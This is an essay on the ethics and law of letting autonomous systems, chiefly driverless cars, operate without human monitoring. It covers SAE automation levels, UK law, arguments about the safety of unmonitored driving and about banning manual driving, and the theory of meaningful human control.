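# Letting autonomous systems act without human monitoring: driverless cars and the idea of meaningful human control

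## What it means for a system to operate without human monitoring

In everyday engineering use, an autonomous system is a machine that carries out a task without a person directing each step. Usually someone watches it work and can take over, but some systems now run without such a person. Driverless taxis are the clearest case. In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted what UN News described as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems (*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Whether societies should allow systems to operate this way, and on what terms, is a question of ethics and law as well as engineering. Much of the philosophical literature on this question concerns *meaningful human control*, the kind of control that many writers think moral responsibility and acceptable use require.

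A passenger in San Francisco orders a car from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. The car arrives with nobody at the wheel and takes the passenger across town. It is unclear who was in control of this ride. The passenger only picked the destination. Waymo's engineers built the software long before the trip and could not see the street. Remote staff may advise a car that gets stuck, but they have nothing to do on an uneventful trip. The software steered and braked, but it did not choose the destination or the purpose of the trip.

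Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September 2026 (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*). Software drives the car, but a licensed driver sits at the wheel, must stay ready to intervene and remains legally responsible for the car throughout. A journalist who took one of the first rides described the driver's hands hovering over the steering wheel.

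People call both cars autonomous. The London car is in *supervised operation*, meaning that the system performs the task itself while a human watches and must step in if needed. The San Francisco car is in *independent operation*, in the strong sense that it performs its task while no human monitors it in order to step in. Philosophers often use "autonomy" to mean *self-government*, an agent's capacity to form and revise its own goals, which neither car has.

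### Ceding control and self-government

The philosopher Michael Wheeler's *Autonomy*, a chapter for the *Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI*, begins with the fear that a superintelligent machine might generate goals that diverge from ours and pursue them at our expense. Such a machine would govern itself in a demanding sense. Wheeler then turns to systems that he thinks raise a more pressing worry because people are handing them significant control within some domain, such as cars, weapons, financial software and medical assistants. These systems need not have any goals beyond those their makers gave them. They matter morally because people have let them act in ways that lives can depend on.

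Control connects the two ideas. Wheeler argues that governance, for a machine, simply means control, as in the Watt governor that regulates the speed of a steam engine. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, he adds that controlling something does not require controlling every force that acts on it. A footballer who allows for the wind can fully control a free kick without controlling the wind. By the same reasoning, rain and reckless drivers do not take control away from the person or system driving the taxi.

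To work out how far a machine could govern itself, Wheeler uses three aspects of control identified by Margaret Boden, a philosopher of artificial intelligence. One is learning, which is how far an agent's own past, rather than its makers' initial design, has shaped the mechanisms behind its behaviour. Another is self-generation, in which order emerges from the interaction of simple parts without an outside designer imposing it. In a well-known simulation by Craig Reynolds, for example, virtual birds fly as a flock and steer around obstacles, though each follows only three rules about its neighbours. The third is reflection, the agent's ability to examine and change its own mechanisms. Autonomy comes in degrees because each of these aspects does.

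A robotaxi scores low on Boden's scale. Its software learned from data, which counts for something, but Boden values learning because it gives each agent an individual history, and the cars in a fleet that runs one trained model would share theirs. A robotaxi also doesn't reflect on how it drives and decide to become a different sort of driver. Wheeler thinks that even an agent that scored high on all of Boden's aspects would not be fully autonomous unless it also arrived at its own "life-plan" and adapted it to experience and evidence.

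Wheeler calls the ceding of control the "milder" sense of autonomy, a word that can mislead. Independent operation is mild compared with a machine that has a life-plan, but a car that nobody is watching is the extreme case compared with the London taxi. When people argue about whether to take the driver out of the London car, the relevant comparison is with supervised operation. Wheeler's category is also slightly wider than independent operation, because it includes a test car that had a safety driver on board, though he remarks that the "gold standard" is surely to do without safety drivers.

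Distinguishing these senses rules out some bad arguments on both sides. People can object to a car driving without human monitoring even if they don't believe it has a mind, and a city that allows this does not give the car any goals.

### Who must watch, and who must respond

A common vocabulary, familiar from debates about weapons, describes people as in, on or off the loop. A person *in the loop* approves each action before the system takes it. A person *on the loop* watches and can override. People *off the loop* can do neither once the system is running. The London driver is on the loop. Everyone is off the loop in the San Francisco car, at least from one second to the next. Over a longer stretch the label fits less well, because the company can still take a car out of service at the end of the day, though that power doesn't help when a child runs into the road.

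Engineers use a finer scale. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard that most laws and companies borrow from, defines six levels, from no automation at level 0 to full automation at level 5. The middle levels differ mainly in who must watch the road and who must respond when something goes wrong.

At level 2, the system steers and controls speed, but it handles only part of detecting and reacting to other things on the road, so the driver has to supervise it the whole time. Under a regulation on driver assistance published in the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, only systems at levels 3 to 5 may permit the driver to disengage from driving.

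At level 3 the system monitors the road, but a person must still respond when needed. SAE International's 2018 edition of the same *Taxonomy* gives the example of a feature that does all the driving in traffic jams on motorways. The person in the driver's seat becomes a "fallback-ready user", who may look away from the road but must take over in good time when the system issues a request. Besides responding to requests, the user must be receptive to vehicle failures that affect driving and must work out whether and how to bring the car to a safe stop, according to the copy of SAE's table in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*.

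At level 4, the system itself monitors and responds, and the people on board are only passengers. Waymo's cars are level 4, as Božović (2026) notes in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation*.

These levels describe the role that a system's design assigns to each party, regardless of what the parties actually do. In SAE's own example, a driver who uses adaptive cruise control and stops paying attention still has the role of driver but is neglecting it. Likewise, a driver who falls asleep in a level 2 car does not make it a driverless car. A system operates independently only when nobody is monitoring it and its design does not require anyone to.

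Level 4 and level 5 systems differ in their *operational design domain*, which Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* describes as when and where a feature's designers mean it to function. A level 4 system's domain might be one city centre, or motorways in daylight. A level 5 system would have no such limits beyond those of a human driver. Any claim that a level 4 car can drive itself therefore applies only to the places and conditions in its domain.

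When the vehicle reaches that edge, or a sensor fails, it must reach a *minimal risk condition*. BSI, in *Minimal risk condition* (2020), defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when the vehicle cannot complete its trip. At level 3 a human may have to bring the car to that state, while at level 4 the system must do so alone. Newly Possible describes the difference for the person inside, who on some trips will need to drive, if prompted, to maintain safety, and on others only to reach the destination. If the person ignores the prompt on the second kind of trip, the car should park and the person should merely arrive late.

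People disagree about whether "parked" can include being stopped in a lane of moving traffic. An essay from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) argues that stopping in the lane counts as minimal risk if a driveshaft snaps in heavy traffic or a blizzard blocks the road. No driver of any kind could reach the shoulder in those cases, so stopping is the best available outcome. If the car instead hits a deer and loses the sensors it needs to find a clear path to the shoulder, it may again have no better option than to stop where it is. But here the car is otherwise sound and the shoulder is free, so only the driving system has failed. The essay proposes distinguishing the state a damaged system can *attain* from the state we should *expect* for that vehicle on that road, and calling any shortfall a failure, even if sometimes a forgivable one.

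The argument for the proposal is that, without an outside standard, a developer could earn level 4 by building a car that halts in the fast lane whenever it fails. If a minimal risk condition is whatever state the system can reach, then every system that can stop always reaches it, so every such system is level 4 and level 3 disappears. This seems right, and it matters for what independence means, because when a car can only stop where it is, everyone behind it has to deal with the problem. Rule-makers have so far left the matter open. Draft UN guidance that GlobalAutoRegs tracks includes stopping in lane among the possible end states, alongside the shoulder, a motorway exit and the nearest parking spot.

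### The British legal definition

The UK Parliament has written the strong sense of independence into law almost word for word. Under section 1(5) of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle travels "autonomously" if its equipment, and not an individual, is controlling it, and no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving of the vehicle". Control means control of the vehicle's motion, so a passenger's choice of destination does not count as control.

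Taken alone, that definition would include a level 2 car whose driver has fallen asleep, since equipment controls the car and nobody monitors it while the driver sleeps. The Act's "self-driving test" excludes such a car. To pass, a vehicle must have a feature that its designers intended for autonomous travel, and it must be capable of such travel safely and legally in the particular locations and circumstances. The government's explanatory notes, *Commentary on provisions of Act* (2024), state that a vehicle does not count as capable of travelling autonomously if it needs an individual to monitor it in order to be safe or legal.

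The word "immediate" is central to the definition. British law provides for features that drive only part of a journey, with a "user-in-charge" who must take the wheel within a set time after a "transition demand". That person has to respond to the demand but does not have to keep watch, so the car can be travelling autonomously with a human in the driver's seat. The Act also provides for journeys with no user-in-charge, which need a licensed operator with general responsibility for detecting and resolving problems. An operator's employee might watch over a fleet from an office. Under the wording of section 1, the cars are still travelling autonomously as long as nobody in that office is ready to intervene immediately in the driving.

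The London taxis do not travel autonomously by this test, however well they drive. On 15 May 2026 Britain opened a permit scheme that allows passenger trials without a driver, but Uber and Wayve used the older route of licensing their cars as private hire vehicles, which requires a human at the wheel. Popa concludes that the driver is there for a legal reason, not a technical one. Whether the cars could do without a driver is still an open question, and by early September no operator in London had completed even the first stage of the permit process that would help to settle it.

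### Wheeler's dilemma

Wheeler uses a fatal crash to consider what this implies for a car that might be able to drive without human monitoring. In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had detected her about six seconds earlier but classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle. About a second before impact, it determined that emergency braking was needed. The engineers had left out automatic emergency braking because they feared that false alarms would make the car behave erratically.

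Wheeler sees a dilemma in the case. If a self-driving car must seek input from a person, on board or remote, before it categorises what is in front of it or acts, it is not autonomous in any reasonable sense, and we lose the benefits of the technology, which may include fewer crashes caused by human error. If we let the car act without that input, we accept the risk of its mistakes, and it becomes harder to decide who is to blame for them. The car cannot be blamed because it is not a moral agent. The blame could fall on the company, the designers, the engineers or the safety driver, if there is one, and Wheeler doubts that any single principle will identify the right one every time.

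He also worries about the kind of mistake these systems might make. Christian Szegedy and colleagues trained a neural network, the type of learning system that self-driving cars depend on, to sort images into cars and non-cars. When they altered a few pixels in pictures of cars, the network classed the cars as something else, though people could see no change. A machine we give control to may classify things differently from us, and we may discover the differences only after it has acted.

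The Tempe crash is an awkward example, though, because a safety driver was on board to supervise the car, and its engineers had not let it brake hard in an emergency. The crash seems to be at least as much a case of people keeping partial control as of giving it up. This suggests that Wheeler's dilemma leaves out an option. He treats relinquishing control and keeping it as "all the available options", but a person on the loop supervises the machine without approving each action. Whether this arrangement combines the advantages of the other two or their faults is an empirical question.

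Wheeler speculates that one solution is to build machines that can reflect on how their actions affect sentient beings and revise their plans accordingly. Full self-government would then ease our worries about the milder kind of autonomy, but it would also revive the fear he began with. He grants that such a machine would need a demonstrable understanding of humankind and empathy for it.

Most people who have to decide about actual cars answer the dilemma in one of four other ways. Some accept the risks of ceding control wherever the machine causes less harm than the people it replaces, and think that holding it back then leads to more deaths. Others think people can keep meaningful human control over an unwatched machine through the way they design and limit it in advance. A third group wants a person to keep watching, since no designer foresees everything that a machine will meet. A fourth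 group objects that an unwatched machine, however good its safety record, can kill someone without anyone who can fairly be held responsible for the death.

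## The argument that safer machines should act alone

The case for letting a car drive with nobody watching rests on results, and its steps are simple:

1. Human driving kills and injures people on a very large scale.
2. If a machine can do the same driving with fewer deaths and injuries, we should allow it to drive.
3. If a human monitor makes the machine no safer, or makes it more dangerous, we should not require one.
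4. So a machine that drives more safely than people, and that a monitor would not improve, should drive alone.

The argument starts from the deaths that human drivers cause, which nobody disputes. The philosophers Sparrow and Howard (2017) remark in *When human beings are like drunk robots* that every engineer they have heard speak on driverless vehicles began with a statistic about road deaths. They themselves write that people driving cars kill 1.25 million people a year. Engineers often add that human error causes more than 90% of crashes, but it doesn't follow that machines could prevent nearly all of them. Goodall (2021) points out in *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles* that bad human drivers would go on hitting automated cars until human driving ended altogether. Machines can also make mistakes that no human would. But the argument only requires that machines do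 less harm overall than human drivers do.

The second step rests on risks we already accept. In *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, Bhargava and Berkey observe that philosophers treat ordinary driving as a standard example of a risk we may impose on others, and that most would reject a theory of risk that forbade it. If the average driver may endanger pedestrians to get to work, it is hard to see why a less dangerous machine may not do so for the same purpose. The condition that the machine be less dangerous is also less hypothetical than it once was. *Building Trust Through Transparency* (Fung, Kilander and Shannon, 2026) reports that Waymo claimed in October 2025 to have 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers.

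The third step favours independent operation only where monitoring doesn't help, a condition that people who like the conclusion tend to forget. If monitoring saved lives, the same reasoning would favour it. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014), in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, imagine that automated cars cut accidents by 15% and that a duty to watch and intervene would lower the death rate by another 15%. In that case, they think, drivers would seem to have a moral obligation to keep watch. But they doubt that people could do it well, and Sparrow and Howard expect an ordinary person supervising a car that is 99.9% reliable to stop paying attention quickly.

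### Whether to ban human driving

Sparrow and Howard go beyond permitting driverless vehicles. They argue that selling the vehicles is unethical while they are less safe than human drivers, but that once they pose less risk to third parties, driving by hand should be illegal. People may have a right to risk their own lives, but their right to endanger others who have not agreed to it is much weaker. Laws against drunk driving show that the public resents risks beyond those needed to get around. In Sparrow and Howard's view, a sober person who drives when a safer way of getting around exists becomes "the moral equivalent of a drunk robot", because they add such a risk.

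They expect lawsuits to challenge manual driving before legislators do. Someone injured by a human driver could argue that the driver was negligent to take over from a safer system, or that the manufacturer was wrong to offer the option. They don't expect a sudden ban on all manual driving, since owners keep a car for about a decade and some enjoy driving. They think a rule for new cars is more likely.

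Bhargava and Berkey supply the principle behind this reasoning. They argue that we must not pursue an end in a way that puts others at significantly higher risk of death and injury than another way that is equally available, comparably effective and comparably costly. They would count even a 5 or 10% difference in risk as significant when it affects a large population. Their argument concerns level 5 cars that are as easy to get as ordinary ones, cost about the same and serve people's purposes equally well, so a robotaxi service that covers part of a city does not make driving wrong for someone who lives outside the service area.

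The legal scholar Michael Dorf, writing in Verdict (2016), compares a ban on human driving to earlier increases in safety standards. He argues that few cars had turn signals before the 1940s, yet nobody now thinks people should be free to sell cars without them just because drivers can signal by hand.

William Ratoff argues against this in *Self-driving Cars and the Right to Drive*. He starts from John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which he reads as allowing the state to forbid an activity only if it violates someone's rights. He grants that we have a right against significant unnecessary risks, but denies that a careful human driver violates it. If someone drives purely for pleasure when they could have stayed at home, all the risk of that drive is unnecessary, yet hardly anyone thinks it wrongs the neighbours. If the same person drives to work by hand when a driverless car was available,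 the unnecessary risk is smaller for a comparable drive, because the driverless car would have carried some risk too. So if the pleasure drive violates nobody's rights, the commute doesn't either.

The argument is a good one, and the disagreement is over how to measure a "significant" risk. In absolute terms, one person's driving is very safe. Americans drove about 93 million miles for each road death in 2014, so Ratoff can set a threshold that drunk driving exceeds and sober driving does not. Bhargava and Berkey instead compare the risk with that of the best available alternative and add it up over a population, and on that measure ordinary driving could come to look quite bad. Müller and Gogoll (2020), in *Should Manual Driving be (Eventually) Outlawed?*, reject the threshold explanation. They use a thought experiment about a hand grenade to argue that the risks of traffic are not negligible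 and that people accept such risks only in return for some form of compensation. If the compensation is that we all get to travel, driverless cars provide it with less risk. They conclude that manually driven cars should leave regular traffic, and propose a way to reconcile this with people's love of driving.

Someone can accept the four-step argument and still oppose a ban. An article in Communications of the ACM gives eating meat as an example. Even if everyone agreed that it was morally bad, we would still have to decide how to regulate it, and respect for people's freedom would bear on that decision. Ratoff's position doesn't support opposition to driverless cars either, because if small unnecessary risks violate nobody's rights, then neither would a driverless car that was no safer than a careful human.

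### The cost of waiting

*The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the policy institute RAND, examined how safe automated cars should be before they are allowed on the road. It compared allowing them once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

In RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), Kalra and Groves describe two of the futures they modelled for the United States. In one, people can buy cars in 2020 that are 10% safer than the average driver. The cars improve until they are about 90% safer in 2035, and 40 years after their introduction they account for 80% of all miles. By 2070 they have saved an estimated 1.1 million lives. In the other future, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. Buyers then adopt them faster, and the cars account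 for 80% of miles after 30 years, but by 2070 they have saved an estimated 580,000 lives. Earlier introduction saved more lives in the long term in all 500 scenarios that Kalra and Groves examined, and in the near term in most of them.

A car that is already safer than the driver it replaces saves lives from the first day, so each year of delay means deaths that could have been prevented. The rest of the estimated benefit depends on the assumption that cars improve faster when they drive more miles in more places. The totals are model outputs, not forecasts, and RAND warns in its documentation that they vary with the user's inputs. Goodall noted in 2021 that advanced automated vehicles were still not on sale to the public, so deployment had already missed the early scenario's starting date.

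Kalra did not conclude that regulators should always pick the lower bar. A crash by even a relatively safe car, she said, could provoke a backlash that stopped the industry, and the right answer was probably somewhere between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect". (Her husband was then president of a company developing autonomous vehicles. RAND disclosed this and stated that it had no influence on the report.)

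A more serious difficulty, I think most regulators would say, is knowing that a car is 10% safer in the first place.

Fatal crashes are rare per mile. An earlier RAND calculation, which Schneier quotes in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, found that autonomous vehicles would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability on deaths and injuries. A regulator therefore can't confirm a 10% advantage in fatal crashes before allowing large numbers of the cars onto the road. If the cars are actually 10% worse, early deployment causes additional deaths until someone notices. The model shows how much harm a delay does if we know that the car is safer, but a regulator has to guess whether it is.

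### People who cannot drive

Independent operation would also help people who can't drive because of age, disability or lack of a licence. Taxis with human drivers already carry them, so driverless taxis would help only through lower fares or more cars. The gain is much larger for private cars, since a blind person can't use one that needs its owner to watch the road. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin note that a duty to intervene would make self-driving cars unavailable to physically impaired, disabled or elderly people.

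These benefits complicate the argument about deaths, because people who become able to travel will add to the miles driven, and total deaths can rise even if deaths per mile fall. Sparrow and Howard cite an estimate that new trips by older people, people with disabilities and people without licences could raise total miles driven by up to 14%. If every car became 10% safer per mile and total miles rose by 14%, deaths would go up by about 3%. Kalra and Groves include changes in travel demand in their model, and much safer cars would more than offset the extra travel. The extra journeys also have value to the people who make them, and we don't normally tell people to stay at home to reduce road deaths.

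### Fewer victims, but different ones

The philosopher Patrick Lin, whom Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin quote at length, finds the lifesaving argument troubling even if its numbers are right. Suppose driverless cars halve American road deaths from 32,000 a year to 16,000. They might do so by saving 20,000 people while being implicated in the deaths of 4,000 others, who would have lived if people had gone on driving. A state that takes individual rights seriously is not supposed to sacrifice some people because others gain more.

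Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin agree about rights, but deny that anyone is being sacrificed. They argue that we should judge the decision by the risks at the time we make it, not by who turns out to be unlucky. If flying from Egypt to South Africa is safer than going by boat, a friend who advises you to fly gives good advice, even if your plane crashes and the boat arrives safely. Likewise, a modern glued-in windscreen may occasionally cause someone's death by delaying their rescue, but fitting it was still in that person's interest, because it improved their chances of survival. If driverless cars lower everyone's risk, then everyone, including the people the cars will eventually kill, has reason beforehand to want them.

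This seems to me the right way to judge a policy whose victims nobody can identify in advance.

But Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin themselves say this reply holds only if no identifiable group's risk goes up. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, the safety engineer Koopman describes a hypothetical case that fails this condition. Affluent people ride in robotaxis with no risk of death, while the risk to pedestrians triples. Total American road deaths would fall from about 40,000 a year to a little over half that, but people who walk because they can't afford the ride would be much worse off. Koopman would rule this out however low the total.

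The condition is also harder to check than it sounds, because the result depends on how finely we sort people into groups. Pedestrians as a whole might be safer while people pushing bicycles across a dark road were in more danger, if the software had trouble classifying them, as it did in Tempe. Wheeler worries that machines make unfamiliar kinds of mistakes, and a weakness in the software can put a group at higher risk that nobody had thought to consider separately. We may learn of it only from a death. That is a reason to look for patterns in crashes as well as counting them, and to withdraw or repair a car when a pattern appears. Human drivers have dangerous patterns too, so the problem doesn't justify preferring them.

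*When Safer Than Average Human Drivers* lists informed consent and voluntary acceptance among the factors that make a risk morally acceptable, along with the balance of benefits and harms, the availability of safer alternatives and a fair distribution.

 

On that list, driverless cars do badly with bystanders, who never agreed to share the street with them. Bystanders never agreed to share it with teenage drivers either, and if every pedestrian had a veto there would be no traffic. That mostly answers the objection, but most adults both drive and walk, so they impose the risks of human driving as well as bearing them. A robotaxi company imposes risks for profit on people who may never use its service. If those people's own risk falls, they are still better off, but they have a fair claim to a say in the terms. Santoni de Sio and Fossa (2023) call for inclusive decisions on transport policy,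 so that companies answering to only a few interests do not set its direction. A public decision of that kind is probably the closest bystanders can come to giving consent.

### Safer than which driver?

"Safer than the average driver" is a lower standard than it sounds, because the average includes people who are drunk, texting or speeding. Goodall remarks that a car matching that average would be "somewhere between drunk and sober". A small share of drivers, many of them young or reckless, cause most fatal crashes, so a car could beat the average and still be more dangerous than most drivers. Sparrow and Howard see a conflict between moral theories over when to introduce such a car. If only total harm counts, we should introduce it as soon as it beats the average. If we owe something to each person separately, we may have to wait until it is safer than most drivers, or even the best one,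 because a careful driver who switched sooner would be taking on extra risk for the benefit of others.

Proponents reply that the conflict won't last long, because they expect engineers to need much less time to get the cars from average to excellent than they needed to reach average. They also argue that even if the conflict does last, governments should accept the trade, because waiting would risk many lives to avoid risking a few. This second reply works better for allowing the cars than for requiring them, since nobody forces careful drivers to take on the extra risk as long as they may keep driving. Even then, if careful drivers are the first to give up driving, a car slightly better than average makes the street more dangerous for everyone else.

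Goodall estimates how far average driving falls short of good driving, using a study that recorded more than 3,500 American drivers over three years. He defines a "model" driver as one who is sober, rested, attentive and cautious. Model driving made up about 18.7% of the driving in the sample but only 12.3% of the crashes, a crash rate about a third below the average. Nearly all of the difference comes from attention. Sobriety alone barely changes the rate, though the data include bumps that caused no damage, and alcohol plays a far larger part in fatal crashes. Drivers with a child in the back seat crashed half as often as the model driver, so people can drive even more safely than the model.

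The public wants much more than that. In a survey of 499 Tianjin residents that Goodall reviews, half would accept a death rate for automated cars only if it was 86% lower than the rate they would accept for human drivers. In another survey, 81% of 504 participants rated themselves safer than the median driver, and most wanted a car safer than themselves. Taken literally, such demands can be impossible to meet. Many people never crash in their lives, so a car required to be as safe as a 99th-percentile driver might never be allowed to crash either.

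Britain has chosen a standard between these extremes. Under the 2024 Act, the safety principles must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for roads to be safer than they would be without these vehicles (Lewis Silkin, *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026). A car could meet the first requirement and still make the roads less safe, for instance by confusing the people around it. The government consulted on a draft of the principles until 9 September 2026, and BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, expects them to go before Parliament in 2027.

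If a careful and competent driver is roughly Goodall's model driver, the British standard requires a crash rate about a third below average, which is much closer to the 10% policy that Kalra and Groves modelled than to near perfection. It would still keep out some cars that are better than average, and in their model that kind of delay leads to more deaths, but it leaves a margin for error in the estimates. Compliance is also easier to prove. According to the government's *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, the draft describes careful driving through behaviours such as anticipating hazards, obeying traffic rules and adapting to road conditions. An examiner can test for those before a car has driven hundreds of millions of miles.

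## The argument that control can be exercised in advance

Even if an examiner can find out how well a car drives, someone may object that nobody controls it once it pulls away unmonitored. The usual reply is that people controlled it earlier, when they built it, tested it and decided where it could go. This reply holds only if a person can control an event hours or months before it happens. Philosophers have spent years working out what kind of control that would be, in a debate that began with weapons.

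### From weapons to cars

In April 2013 Article 36, a British organisation that works to prevent harm from weapons, criticised the UK government's policy on autonomous weapons. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) argued for a duty in international law to keep individual attacks under "meaningful human control". The philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) credits the phrase to Richard Moyes of Article 36.

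The word "meaningful" mattered because a human can be present without controlling anything. Article 36's *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013) gave the example of a person who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on and has no other information. The weapon can't fire without that person, so they are in the loop, but they contribute no judgement.

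From the start, the phrase "meaningful human control" did not specify when the control had to happen. Article 36 (2014) said people already expect control over when, where and how weapons are used, and over their effects. A commander can settle much of that before an attack. But Article 36 (2016) listed timely human judgement and a potential for timely intervention among the key elements of such control, which sounds more like having someone watch the weapon while it operates.

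Liu and Xu (2025) write in *Human-controllable AI* that the phrase "meaningful human control" had become a central theme of United Nations talks on autonomous weapons by 2014. The UN's expert group now prefers "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Wood thinks this is probably because some states found the older wording too political. The older wording has also spread outside the UN, and Calvert (2025) traces it from defence to driving and healthcare in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. The question of human control is not yet pressing in surgery, because surgeons usually direct the robot's movements themselves. Apart from weapons, driving is possibly where researchers have applied the idea most.

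### Guidance control

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) complained that policymakers and engineers had no detailed theory of what meaningful human control meant. They found one in the debate about free will, where *compatibilists* hold that people can be responsible for what they do even if prior causes fully explain it. This view suits machines because, if responsibility depended on a special human power to escape causation, handing any decision to a machine might end responsibility for it.

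The compatibilists John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that a person is responsible for an action only if they have *guidance control* over it. This control depends on two conditions concerning the mechanism that produced the action, meaning whatever process led the person to decide.

The mechanism must respond to reasons, which means that in a broad enough range of circumstances, a person acting on it would recognise a strong reason to act or to hold back, and would follow it. Someone with agoraphobia may see a stranger in the street who needs help and recognise this as a strong reason to go out, yet be unable to leave the house because of the phobia.

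The mechanism must also be the agent's own. Agents make it their own by seeing that their decisions affect the world, accepting that others may praise or blame them for the effects, and basing both beliefs on good evidence. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons very well, but the reasons are someone else's. A person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is responsible for the result, because they knew the coin was random.

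Fischer and Ravizza meant processes inside one person's head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the mechanism to include machines, other people and the interfaces between them. They draw on philosophers who hold that human thinking already happens partly through tools. If a driving system is part of the mechanism through which people act, both conditions can apply to it.

### Tracking and tracing

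The *tracking condition* adapts the idea of responsiveness to reasons. It requires a system under meaningful human control to respond to the human moral reasons and the facts that are relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software separate a person from the result.

The word "tracking" comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a true belief counts as knowledge only if it tracks the truth, so that you would not hold it if it were false. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies and classified new pictures correctly. It was detecting snow, which appeared behind most of the wolves, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf.

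Tracking therefore depends on what a system would do in different circumstances, and a good record doesn't establish that. A car that has never hit a cyclist may have met cyclists only in daylight. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for software that works by probabilities. They think we need a reasonable threshold for how reliably a system must respond, which will vary with the purpose.

The reasons can be those of designers, legislators or other people involved, not only those of the person nearest the machine. They also need not be good reasons, so a system can be under meaningful human control and still do terrible things. For example, a commander who knows that a weapon can't tell soldiers from civilians, and uses it anyway to gain an advantage, has control over the attack and is culpable for it.

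The *tracing condition* adapts ownership. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash, but we trace their responsibility back to the decision to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this from one person's past to all the people who design, deploy or use a system. At least one of them must be able to understand what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be able to understand that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects.

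The same person must have both kinds of understanding. Suppose programmers know a weapon's limits well but consider the commander responsible for its use, while the commander accepts that responsibility but overestimates what the weapon can do. Even if everyone is acting in good faith, the system is not under meaningful human control.

On this account, human monitoring doesn't guarantee control and isn't always necessary for it. The person monitoring may be unable to influence the part of the process that matters, lack information, or be psychologically unable to respond in time. The philosopher Peter Asaro and others have insisted that a human must decide on each attack close to the time it happens. Mark Roorda replied that commanders keep control if they follow proper targeting procedures before they release the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda on the principle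 that a controller can be distant in space and time.

But they doubt that existing procedures are enough. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, listed what a general would have to assess before releasing such a weapon, including its accuracy, its ability to comply with the law on that particular battlefield, the enemy's chances of tampering with its software, and the training of its operators. Control in advance removes the need to monitor the weapon, but it requires whoever decides to deploy it to understand a great deal beforehand.

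### A supervised car and a driverless taxi

On a main road, the driver of a level 2 car might read messages while the software steers and keeps its distance, even though the driver should be supervising. If a white lorry then crosses ahead, the software might classify it as sky, as happened in a fatal crash in 2016.

The driver has an excellent reason to brake, and the brakes would work if the driver pressed the pedal. But the system consists of the car and the driver together, and it would continue at the same speed whether or not there was a lorry ahead. It therefore fails the tracking condition, though the same car with an attentive driver might pass.

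It probably fails the tracing condition too, because neither the driver nor the engineers understand both the car's limits and their own responsibility for what it does. The driver knows the law holds them responsible, but believes the car can cope. The engineers know it sometimes can't, but regard watching for lorries as the driver's job. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want designers to study whether drivers are able and motivated to do their part, and propose new training and licensing where they are not.

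The driverless taxi in San Francisco has no one at the brake, so tracking depends on how its software responds to reasons that people had beforehand. The passenger wants to cross town, the city wants cars to obey its traffic rules, and people in the street don't want to be hit. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would require an automated car to follow all the traffic rules and some unwritten conventions, but not one person's own version of them. A taxi that won't run a red light for a passenger in a hurry is therefore still tracking the right reasons.

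A driverless car would not be under meaningful human control if it avoided people only when its software had labelled them correctly. The Uber test car that hit a woman in Tempe seems to have had this fault. Its software changed its classification of her several times, though the reason to avoid her was the same whatever the label.

Suppose a manager at the taxi company knows that the cars see poorly in thick fog, has the authority to keep them off the road, and expects to be held responsible if she doesn't. She then meets the tracing condition for a crash in fog, even if she is asleep when it happens. If instead the engineers mention the problem in a report that the operations staff never read, and each department assumes the other will decide whether the cars run in fog, nobody meets the condition, for the same reason as with the programmers and the overconfident commander.

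So the driverless taxi can be under meaningful human control even when the car with a person at the wheel is not. Whether a real taxi is under such control depends partly on how its company divides knowledge and authority, which passengers and pedestrians cannot see.

The company could also make tracking easier by changing the road. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a car unable to deal safely with pedestrians and cyclists might still be under control on a road that keeps them away. This is the clearest example of control exercised in advance, but it would make a city taxi much less useful.

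### Whose reasons count

A driver may want to make a turn now, be home by seven, and live in a town where cars stop for children. Calvert describes a "proximity scale", developed in earlier research on automated driving, that orders reasons like these from immediate to distant. Immediate reasons explain how a vehicle carries out a strategy, and distant ones explain why it has that strategy. Drivers typically supply the immediate reasons, while society supplies distant ones as values and norms.

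When a driver's reasons conflict, it matters which takes priority. A driver who swerves for an exit at the last second has an immediate reason to turn and a more distant reason to get home alive. If the car follows the steering wheel, it serves the first reason and puts the second at risk. A car that prevented the swerve could be more responsive to what the driver wants overall, so more automation can sometimes mean more control. Someone still has to decide which reasons take priority, and engineering can't settle that. A car that always put the distant reason first would also override drivers who know what they are doing.

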